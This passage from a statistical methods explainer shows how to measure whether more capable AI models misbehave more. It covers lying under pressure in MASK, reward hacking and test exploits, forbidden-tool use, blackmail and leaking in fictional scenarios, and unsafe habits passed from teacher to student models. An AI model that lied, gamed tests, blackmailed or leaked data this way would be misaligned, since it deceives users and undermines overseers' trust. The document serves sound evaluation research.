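The gap measures how far a passing test report overstates a program's quality, which is useful to a customer, but it is weak evidence about whether capability changes a model's inclination to cheat. Plotting the share of deliberate exploits against capability would be better evidence. Results can also depend on whether one counts cases or measures their size. In an earlier version of the work, on code for graphics processors, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of reward hacking among three models (70.5%) but the largest average gap, while Claude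 Opus 4.5 had the highest rate (84.0%) but the smallest gap.

### Lies, honest answers and evasions in MASK

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. They put a model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press release for someone with something to hide. Then they asked it neutral questions about the same fact several times, without the pressure, to establish what it believed. They counted the statement as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true.

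Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of models' beliefs and −0.60 with honesty. The honesty score was the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so evasive answers counted as honest, as did cases where the model had no consistent belief to contradict.

Small models often had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without one, the negative correlation weakened. They also tried a stricter measure that counts a model as lying on a question if it lies in any of ten attempts. On that measure, with the same cases left out, they found no correlation.

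The choice of score can move a model from most honest to least honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, had both the lowest rate of lying in the full results (13.1% of cases) and the lowest rate of honest answers (13.9%).

The seven Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba show the same problem across a range of sizes. The first three columns come from the MASK results. The last column gives lies as a share of lies and honest answers combined.

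| Weights (billions) | Honest (%) | Lied (%) | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 51 |
| 3 | 30.7 | 33.8 | 52 |
| 7 | 28.9 | 39.0 | 57 |
| 14 | 26.5 | 47.7 | 64 |
| 32 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 60 |
| 72 | 23.2 | 49.2 | 68 |

The Spearman correlation between size and honesty is −0.96 if honesty means not lying, and 0.14 if it means giving an honest answer. The largest model's lying rate was 3.2 times as high as the smallest's, mostly because the share of cases that ended in either a lie or an honest answer rose from 31% to 72%, a factor of 2.3. The share of lies among those cases rose by a factor of only 1.4. So larger Qwen2.5 models seem more inclined to lie under pressure, but much less so than the raw lying rates suggest. The share of lies is also an imperfect measure, because the cases that ended in neither a lie nor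 an honest answer include deliberate evasion as well as confusion.

A later forum analysis compared MASK's published honesty scores with three capability benchmarks and found correlations in the opposite direction. These scores again counted everything except lies as honest.

| Capability benchmark | Models | Correlation with honesty | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 28 | 0.15 | −0.21 to 0.50 |
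| ARC-AGI-1 (visual pattern puzzles) | 26 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| LiveBench (a broad mix of tasks) | 24 | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 |

Since the honesty score was the same, the change of sign must come from the models or the measure of capability, both of which differed. The original tests included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which rarely had beliefs to contradict and so could appear honest. Leaderboards for hard benchmarks mostly list larger and newer models, so this effect was probably smaller among them. Computing power is also a poor proxy for a benchmark score when newer models need less of it to reach the same score.

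The three correlations also differ from one another, but their intervals overlap a great deal and the sets of models were not identical, so the differences could be due to chance. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied unusually often for its capability, raised the correlations to 0.32, 0.58 and 0.59.

### What goes into a capability score

An analyst can combine several benchmarks instead of choosing one, and a common method is principal component analysis. The analyst rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Benchmarks that rise and fall together get large weights, and a benchmark unrelated to the others gets a weight near zero.

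Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this method to check whether safety benchmarks were actually measuring capability. Their capability score for 26 chat models was the first principal component of the models' results on 12 benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and many safety benchmarks, scaled so that higher meant safer. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was −0.67 for resisting sycophancy and −0.50 for behaving well in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that reward ruthlessness. The researchers suggest that tests of moral knowledge track capability more closely than tests of moral conduct do, but they advise measuring the correlation for each new benchmark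 rather than assuming this pattern holds.

Their clearest example of a mixed score concerns calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a standard measure, can be split into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are about 0.05 and 0.24. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and calibration as measured by the Brier score. The correlation was 0.20 when they used a measure that left out the second part.

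A high correlation does not prove that a safety benchmark measures capability, though. When *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the results, a commenter objected that more capable models also tended to come later, when developers presumably did more safety work. The correlation might then reflect the history of AI development more than what the benchmark measures. Co-author adamk agreed that people shouldn't infer causation from the correlations, which depend on the models and capability benchmarks in the sample. He defended them as a practical first step toward learning which problems will persist as models improve, and said the method makes most sense among models trained with similar techniques, or even within one model family.

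The capability score can also partly reflect who developed the model. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the same data. The first component explained about half the variation and gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

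If developers' models differ in both their strengths and their behavior, the choice of benchmark can reverse a correlation. Suppose one developer's model scores 70 on computer tasks and 50 on mathematics and misbehaves 10% of the time, while another developer's model scores 50 and 70 and misbehaves 30% of the time. Misbehavior then falls with capability on a plot that uses computer tasks and rises on one that uses mathematics. Averaging the two benchmarks avoids this reversal, but both models then score 60, which shows that the plots were comparing developers.

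Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. In the second case, however, "capability" summarizes many separate investments, which are unlikely to all affect misbehavior equally.

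### How noise weakens a correlation and spoils an adjustment

Even a score that measures the right thing contains noise. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation across models that reflects real differences between them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how noise affects a correlation. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the capability and misbehavior scores, then

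$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

This weakening is called attenuation. Suppose models' true rates of misbehavior average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 100). With only 20 test runs per model, chance adds a variance of about 80, so the reliability of the misbehavior score is 100/180, or 0.56. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.60 will appear as about 0.42. With 200 runs per model, the reliability of the misbehavior score rises to 0.93 and the observed correlation rises to about 0.55.

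A near-zero correlation from a short test is therefore weak evidence that capability and misbehavior are unrelated. But the formula holds only if errors in the two scores are uncorrelated. If the testing software mishandles one model's commands, both its capability score and its misbehavior score may drop, which pushes the correlation upward. More runs will not correct this error, or fix a test that measures skill when it was supposed to measure inclination.

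Noise causes a different problem when the analyst adjusts for capability. Suppose misbehavior depends only on capability, and developers happen to use more reinforcement learning on more capable models. Capability has a correlation of 0.8 with both misbehavior and the amount of reinforcement learning, which gives those two a correlation of 0.64 with each other. An analyst who adjusted for true capability would get a partial correlation of zero and correctly conclude that reinforcement learning had no effect of its own. With a capability score whose reliability is 0.7, the result is

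$$\frac{0.64 - 0.7 \times 0.64}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.64} \approx 0.35$$

The noisy capability score removes only part of the confounding, so reinforcement learning appears to affect misbehavior even though it does not. Adding more models would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Averaging many benchmarks is one way to make the capability score more reliable, which would reduce the error.

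### Measuring inclination separately from ability

The most direct fix is to score each model only on scenarios in which it has shown it can misbehave. In the first example, with 100 scenarios per model, the weak model misbehaved in 6 of the 20 scenarios where it could, and the strong one in 27 of 90. Both rates are 30%, which matches the models' true inclination to misbehave. The weak model's rate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 52%, compared with 22% to 40% for the strong one. The weak model's 20 scenarios are also probably the easiest, and the temptation in them may be different, so it is better to compare models on scenarios where all of them can misbehave.

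Researchers can also give every model the means to misbehave. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al.) gave each model two simulated tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returned an error, and messages put increasing pressure on the model to finish. This removes most of the difficulty of doing harm, but not every difference in skill. A model had to gather information with other tools before it could use the safe tool, whereas the forbidden tool needed no input, so a weak model might turn to the forbidden tool because it was easier to use. The forbidden tool's name also affected the results. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the tool 15.8% of the time when its name sounded harmful and 59.3% when it sounded harmless, although the description and warnings were the same.

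Easy questions serve a similar purpose when the behavior is a choice between answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each of their questions a third option that neither a strongly cautious nor a strongly reckless model should choose. A model that often picks it is probably guessing or confused.

Where ability still varies, a study should report refusals and failures separately. A model may decline to misbehave, try and fail, or never notice the opportunity, and a single "safe" category combines all three. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does part of this by planting flaws in 21 text games and reporting how often each model exploits them and how often it wins without doing so. Exploitation rates varied widely because some of the flaws were easier to find than others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, declines to draw a general conclusion about scale from reward-hacking rates across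 models. It recommends that studies also state whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, how researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after researchers closed the loophole.

Matched harmless tasks can show how much of a low misbehavior score is due to inability. If the misbehavior is copying weights to a forbidden server, researchers can ask the same model to copy an ordinary log file to a permitted one, using the same commands. If the model manages this 90% of the time but copies the weights in only 5% of scenarios, trouble with the commands evidently doesn't explain the low rate. The harmless task should also be as hard to notice as the chance to misbehave. If that chance depends on a line in the middle of a long email, researchers can put a harmless instruction in the same place and count how many models follow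 it.

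## Counting how many independent models there are

A plot of capability against misbehavior usually includes closely related models. The MASK honesty results, for example, include seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If a quirk in Alibaba's training data made Qwen2.5 models more likely to lie, it would probably show up in all seven, and an analyst who treated them as unrelated would count the same quirk seven times. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would provide as much information as the related models in the sample. Estimating it requires knowing which models are related and how much more similar their scores are as a result.

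### How models come to resemble one another

Models resemble each other most when they share weights. A fine-tuned model starts from another model's weights and usually stays close to them, and a merged model combines the weights of several. Models from one developer may be trained separately but still share a recipe, including the data filters, the graders and the written guidelines for good conduct. Developers that share neither weights nor recipes still draw on much of the same public web, and they sometimes distill one another's models. Earlier models' outputs can also end up in later models' training data by accident, because people post chat transcripts online and developers collect them with the rest of the web.

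Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. They built family trees from the parent models that uploaders had listed, then compared the models' metadata, such as license, language and task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would change in its own way. Fine-tuners evidently tend to make the same changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English.

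The study compared labels and documentation, so it is only indirect evidence of how models behave. But if many people fine-tune on the same popular datasets, their models' behavior may also shift in the same direction. Models fine-tuned from the same parent would then be less independent than their differences from that parent suggest.

Records of model ancestry are also incomplete. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face had no information about their ancestry. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared the weights of models with those of their listed parents. Of 101 listed parents, two appeared unrelated to the supposed child, and several other models were closer to a different model than to their listed parent.

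### Shared mistakes across developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by random choice.

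They then used regression to see which characteristics predicted shared mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points of agreement and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. More accurate models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. If misbehavior follows the same pattern, the most capable models on a scatter plot are also the least independent, which would be a serious problem because points at the ends of the capability range have the most influence on the slope.

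Random guessing is a weak comparison, though, because almost every model tends to choose certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that two models gave the same wrong answer up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. For each pair among their 38 models, they therefore estimated the expected agreement from the other 36 models' wrong answers. They also measured how differently two models write by checking how much space a file-compression program saves when it compresses their answers together, which depends on the patterns the answers share. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average partial correlation was −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning.

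The 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one odd model affects 37 data points. Tieman and Markou therefore used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and redoing the calculation. They drew models instead of pairs, so that all of a model's pairs entered or left the sample together. The resulting 95% confidence interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks.

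Drawing individual models still treats siblings as independent. Ritch drew whole lineages instead. In one test, a method for tracing ancestry correctly placed a parent between two of its descendants in 66.7% of 450 sets of three models. The 95% interval would be about 62% to 71% if the sets were independent, but drawing lineages widened it to 27% to 75%.

### Inferring relationships from outputs

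The ancestry method in that test was PhyloLM, which Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri introduced in *PhyloLM* (2024). It borrows from genetics, where researchers estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each variant of a gene is in each. PhyloLM uses the opening words of a text in place of a gene and a model's possible continuations in place of the variants. Yax and colleagues gave each model 128 openings from mathematical solutions or computer code, collected 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. If $P_1(a \mid g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of opening $g$ that begin with $a$, the similarity between two models is

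$$S = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_1(a \mid g)^2 \, \sum_{g,a} P_2(a \mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance is $-\log S$. Suppose there is one opening with two possible continuations. One model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, and the other 60% and 40%. The similarity is 0.56/0.595, or 0.94, and the distance is 0.06. An algorithm called neighbor joining then builds a tree by repeatedly connecting the closest models or branches, after allowing for how far each is from everything else.

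Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. It correctly reconstructed the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B, and it mostly grouped models by family. But it mixed the OPT and Pythia families with one of the Falcon models, probably because all were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. So the method detects shared data as well as shared weights.

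The tree is an imperfect record of descent. The algorithm places every model at the tip of a branch, even models such as Mistral 7B that have descendants in the same sample. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that the tree has no root, so it does not show which model came from which. Chat interfaces add hidden text to the prompt, which makes closed models harder to compare. In Ritch's test on 117 models with documented ancestry, PhyloLM correctly separated 20 of 49 families from the other models, while Ritch's own method, which compares weights, separated 35.

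The two methods' results differ most for models that behave alike without sharing weights. The table gives Ritch's median distances. The maximum weight distance, 1.57, means that the weights appear unrelated. The two scales are not comparable.

| Relationship | Distance by weights | Distance by outputs (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
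| Independent weights, same developer | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Independent weights, different developers | 1.57 | 1.16 |

The student–teacher figures come from only a few pairs of models, while the same-developer figure comes from thousands. The same-developer figure counts against PhyloLM as a way to trace descent, because it shows that models with unrelated weights can look related. But that resemblance is useful to someone analyzing a plot of misbehavior against capability, because models that behave alike provide much of the same evidence whether or not they share weights.

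Comparing weights can show that two models are related, but not that they are independent in the sense an analyst needs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. Ritch found that two training runs of a small model, Pythia-410M, ended with a weight distance of 1.55, almost the maximum, even though they started from the same weights and used nearly identical data.

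Two models may be close on PhyloLM's distance partly because they are equally capable. Yax and colleagues used the distance to predict benchmark scores for model families left out of the fitting, and the predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. Agreement on how to continue a mathematical solution is also weak evidence that two models would be equally likely to cheat.

### Habits that pass from teacher to student

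Several recent experiments tested behavior directly. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had this model write sequences of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Training on the first model's correct solutions to school math problems had a similar effect.

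In a related test, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model's preference for a particular animal passed to student models trained on numbers the teacher generated, but only when teacher and student had the same or closely matched starting models. Such transfer could make one developer's models resemble one another, but it would not explain resemblance between different developers' models.

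Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a model can pick up behavioral tendencies from another developer's model by training on its ordinary worked answers. They fine-tuned two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to act as teachers, one more willing to risk human harm in pursuit of a goal and the other less willing. They had both versions answer the same science questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained smaller models on one set or the other. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 28% of test scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 52% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. The two resulting versions of Granite scored almost the same on new science questions, so their conduct differed without a matching difference in capability.

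However, the transfer was not reliable. With a Mistral teacher, the Granite students barely differed. Even with the Qwen teacher, the students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model and its teacher will get similar scores on every test of misbehavior.

Other experiments suggest that filtering the teacher's text does not always prevent transfer. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, removed every example of a destructive action from a teacher's output. Students still chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2% before training, although the three training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can pass to a student even when the teacher only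 scores text the student wrote. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when distillation does transfer a teacher's behavior, it passes on mistakes disproportionately.

How far these results apply to commercial models is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes hidden transfer to a low-compute fine-tuning method called LoRA, which Dang and colleagues used throughout. Most of these researchers also deliberately gave their teacher models a strong tendency to misbehave. A commercial model with a slight tendency to cheat may pass on much less of it.

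### Effective sample size for an average

Suppose an analyst wants the average misbehavior score of $n$ models from developers with $m$ models each. Every score has variance $\sigma^2$, and two scores from the same developer have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum of one developer's scores includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

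For unrelated models the variance would be $m\sigma^2$, so relatedness multiplies it by the term in square brackets. Dividing the number of models by that term gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If models from the same developer are no more alike than models from different developers, $\rho$ is 0 and the effective sample size is the number of models. If models from the same developer are identical, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of developers.

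Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to a panel of nine language models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Treating the panel as a single group of nine gives

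$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding more similar judges to the panel could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%.

The figure of 2.18 does not apply to a correlation between capability and misbehavior. If some influence raised every model's misbehavior score by five points, the average would rise by five points, but the correlation with capability would not change. Similarity that all models share equally therefore doesn't matter for a correlation, but it does matter how much more alike models from the same developer are than models from different developers.

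### Effective sample size for a correlation

In the formula for the Pearson correlation, each model contributes a product: its distance from average capability times its distance from average misbehavior. Two related models repeat each other's evidence to the extent that these products are alike. Write $x$ and $y$ for capability and misbehavior, rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that the two are unrelated. For two models from the same developer, the expected value of the two products multiplied together is

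$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 y_1 \cdot x_2 y_2] = \mathbb{E}[x_1 x_2]\;\mathbb{E}[y_1 y_2] = \rho_x \rho_y$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the similarity within developers of capability, and $\rho_y$ is the similarity within developers of misbehavior. Their product takes the place of $\rho$ in the earlier formula:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_x \rho_y}$$

Suppose there are 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and both similarities are 0.6, meaning that differences between developers account for 60% of the variation in each score and differences among each developer's own models account for the other 40%. The effective sample size is then 40/(1 + 4 × 0.36), or about 16. The table shows the effective sample size for other values.

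| Similarity of capability | Similarity of misbehavior | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |

Dependence among a developer's models distorts the correlation little if it affects only capability or only misbehavior. Suppose a developer's five models all misbehave 10 points more than average but range from very weak to very capable. They raise both ends of the plot, which adds scatter without tilting the fitted line much. If all five were highly capable, they would raise only the right-hand end, and a tendency they share because of their developer would look like five separate pieces of evidence that capability makes models misbehave. The distortion is also small if the five models are equally capable but their misbehavior varies independently, because they then provide five separate measurements of misbehavior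 at one level of capability.

The formula is an approximation, and it assumes every developer has the same number of models. When the numbers differ, an analyst can replace $m-1$ with the average number of siblings per model. Suppose one developer supplies 19 of the 40 models and the other seven supply three each. The 19 models have 18 siblings each and the other 21 have two each, for an average of 9.6. If both similarities are 0.6, the effective sample size falls from 16 to 9.

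Links between developers can reduce the effective sample size further. If four of the eight developers each distilled a different one of the other four's models, and each student's models were as similar to its teacher's as to one another, the models would in effect form four groups of ten. The effective sample size would again be about 9. Many developers don't disclose their teachers, so an analyst may have to calculate the effective sample size with and without suspected links and report both. The two similarities are also hard to estimate from eight developers, which is another reason to give a range. Using a smaller effective sample size corrects for false precision but doesn't address confounders.

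### Which variants to count once

Some dots on a scatter plot represent the same model under different settings. Many models let users choose how long they reason before answering, and a leaderboard may list low, medium and high settings separately. These settings use the same weights, so the analyst should choose one and use it for both the capability and the misbehavior tests. Compressed copies that store each weight with less precision should usually count as the same model too. Ritch found a weight distance of only 0.02 between one model and its 8-bit copy.

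Dated snapshots are updates that a developer releases under the same model name. Averaging their scores into one data point is a reasonable default because versions of one model can behave quite differently. For example, the two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4 did so in Apollo Research's tests.

Counting fine-tuned models takes more judgment. If adapting a model to legal documents hardly changes its general skills and conduct, the adapted version adds almost no new information and can share a data point with the original. A fine-tune that substantially changes capability or conduct deserves its own point, but the analyst should group it with the original when calculating the effective sample size. The same goes for different sizes of one model. Analysts should set these rules before they look at the misbehavior scores, so they can't keep or drop variants until the correlation looks the way they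 expected.

Some analysts may prefer to keep only one model per developer. In the example with 40 models, this leaves eight, although the full set was equivalent to about 16 independent models. It also discards every comparison between models that share a recipe, which are the comparisons least affected by differences between developers. If the analyst keeps each developer's most capable model, the eight will probably be close together in capability, which makes any relationship harder to detect. With five models from each of eight developers, there are 390,625 ways to choose one from each, so an analyst who takes this approach should try about a thousand at random and report how much the correlation varies.

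## How uncertain a correlation from a few dozen models is

An analyst can use a correlation and an estimate of how many independent models it rests on to calculate how far chance may have moved the correlation. With 20 independent models, chance can easily move it by 0.4 in either direction.

### Fisher's interval, step by step

A correlation cannot go above 1 or below −1, which makes its sampling errors lopsided. If the true correlation is 0.9, a sample can give a result far below that but not far above it. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale near its ends:

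$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On the new scale the errors are roughly symmetrical, and their typical size, the standard error, depends only on the number of independent models:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

To get a 95% interval, the analyst converts $r$ to $z$, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts both ends back with $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$. For a correlation of 0.40 from 20 models, $z$ is 0.424 and the standard error is 0.243, so the interval runs from −0.052 to 0.899 on Fisher's scale and from −0.05 to 0.72 as a correlation.

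| Independent models | Smallest correlation significant at 5% | 95% interval around an observed 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | −0.31 to 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.63 |

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if results at least that far from zero would turn up in no more than 5% of samples when the true correlation is zero. In a small study, only large correlations meet this threshold, so significant results tend to be overestimates. If the true correlation is 0.3 and a study has ten models, a positive result has to be at least 0.63 to be significant, more than twice the true value. Readers who pay attention only to significant results from small studies will see mostly inflated ones.

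Fisher's formula assumes that both scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. Misbehavior scores often don't, because many models may score near zero while a few score far above it. Spearman correlations are more reliable for such data but need a slightly wider interval. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) proposes multiplying Fisher's standard error by $\sqrt{1+r^2/2}$, which makes it 4% larger for a correlation of 0.40.

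The confidence interval still applies even if someone has tested every leading model. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide to analyzing data that come in groups, distinguishes two views of uncertainty. On one view, uncertainty comes from drawing a sample from a fixed population, so a complete census would leave none. On the other, the data are one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently. The second view fits better here because the claim that capability drives misbehavior is about the process that produces models, including models nobody has trained yet.

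### When correlations settle down

In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) used simulations to estimate how large a sample in psychology must be before adding more cases stops changing the correlation much. They created populations of a million cases with a known correlation and drew 100,000 samples from each. They started each sample at 20 cases, added one case at a time up to 1,000, and recalculated the correlation at each step. They counted a correlation as stable from the point after which it stayed within a chosen distance of the true value.

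When the true correlation was 0.2 and the tolerance was 0.10 either way, 80% of the samples had settled by 238 cases. When the true correlation was 0.4, 80% had settled by 181. The researchers concluded that samples in typical psychological research should approach 250. In one of their own datasets, the correlation between two personality scales was 0.69 after 20 participants, settled at about the 161st, and was 0.26 after 274.

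These numbers depend on whether the tolerance is defined in ordinary correlation units or on Fisher's scale. The researchers meant to use Fisher's scale, but a misplaced parenthesis in their program left the tolerance in ordinary units, according to the correction in *corEvol*, their public code repository. On Fisher's scale, the required sample is about 260 cases whatever the true correlation. The researchers now think ordinary units were the better choice.

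Nobody who studies leading AI models has 250 independent ones, but a looser standard is achievable. When the true correlation was 0.4, the estimate settled to within 0.20 of it by 43 cases in 80% of samples and by 84 cases in 95% of them. With a few dozen independent models, researchers can therefore distinguish a strong relationship from none, but they cannot reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.5.

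### A sample that grew from 7 models to 40

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked how several correlations changed as they tested more models. They first ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model acts as the agent and receives harmful tasks, and a high safety score means that it completed little of the harmful work.

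After seven models had been tested, there seemed to be a trade-off between the two benchmarks. The models that were best at recognizing harmless records were also the most willing to carry out harmful tasks, and the Spearman correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64. After 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Fisher's interval for the seven-model result runs from −0.94 to 0.22, so that result was already compatible with no correlation.

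Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about the share expected if there were no true correlation. The later result has a Fisher interval from −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderate trade-off could still exist.

The same researchers measured how capability relates to misbehavior. Their capability score averages a model's results, put on a common scale, on 500 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To measure misbehavior, they put each model through fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions. The safety score is the share of decisions in which the model did neither. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

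Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with this safety score, so more capable models tended to blackmail and leak more. On Fisher's scale, −0.44 becomes −0.472, and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{18}$, or 0.236. The interval is

$$-0.472 \pm 1.96 \times 0.236 = -0.934 \text{ to } -0.010$$

which converts back to −0.73 to −0.01. It excludes zero by a hair, and it stops doing so with Bonett and Wright's correction for Spearman correlations, which gives −0.74 to 0.01.

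Both calculations treat the 21 models as independent. If each developer's models were so similar that they counted as one, the effective sample size would be nine and the interval would be about −0.85 to 0.32. The right answer probably lies between these extremes. Wang and colleagues estimated the interval by resampling the models (bootstrapping) and got −0.85 to 0.09.

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues added newer models, for a total of 40 models from 12 developers with usable results on this test. The correlation shrank to −0.16, with an interval of −0.54 to 0.22. The earlier estimate of −0.44 lies inside that interval, so the larger sample didn't refute the smaller one. They also estimated the change in the correlation directly as 0.27, with an interval of −0.25 to 0.78. The data are therefore compatible with no change or with the original relationship disappearing completely.

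The larger sample also contains the original 21 models, so it is not a fresh test. The 19 new models alone had a correlation of +0.07. An analyst can compare two separate groups by subtracting their correlations on Fisher's scale, where the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{18}+\frac{1}{16}} \approx 0.34$$

The difference is 0.54, with an interval of −0.13 to 1.22. The relationship looks weaker among the newer models, but 19 models are too few to establish this. Before testing the last 13 models, Wang and colleagues predicted in writing that the correlation across all the models would fall between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation did fall within that range, but its interval included −0.44.

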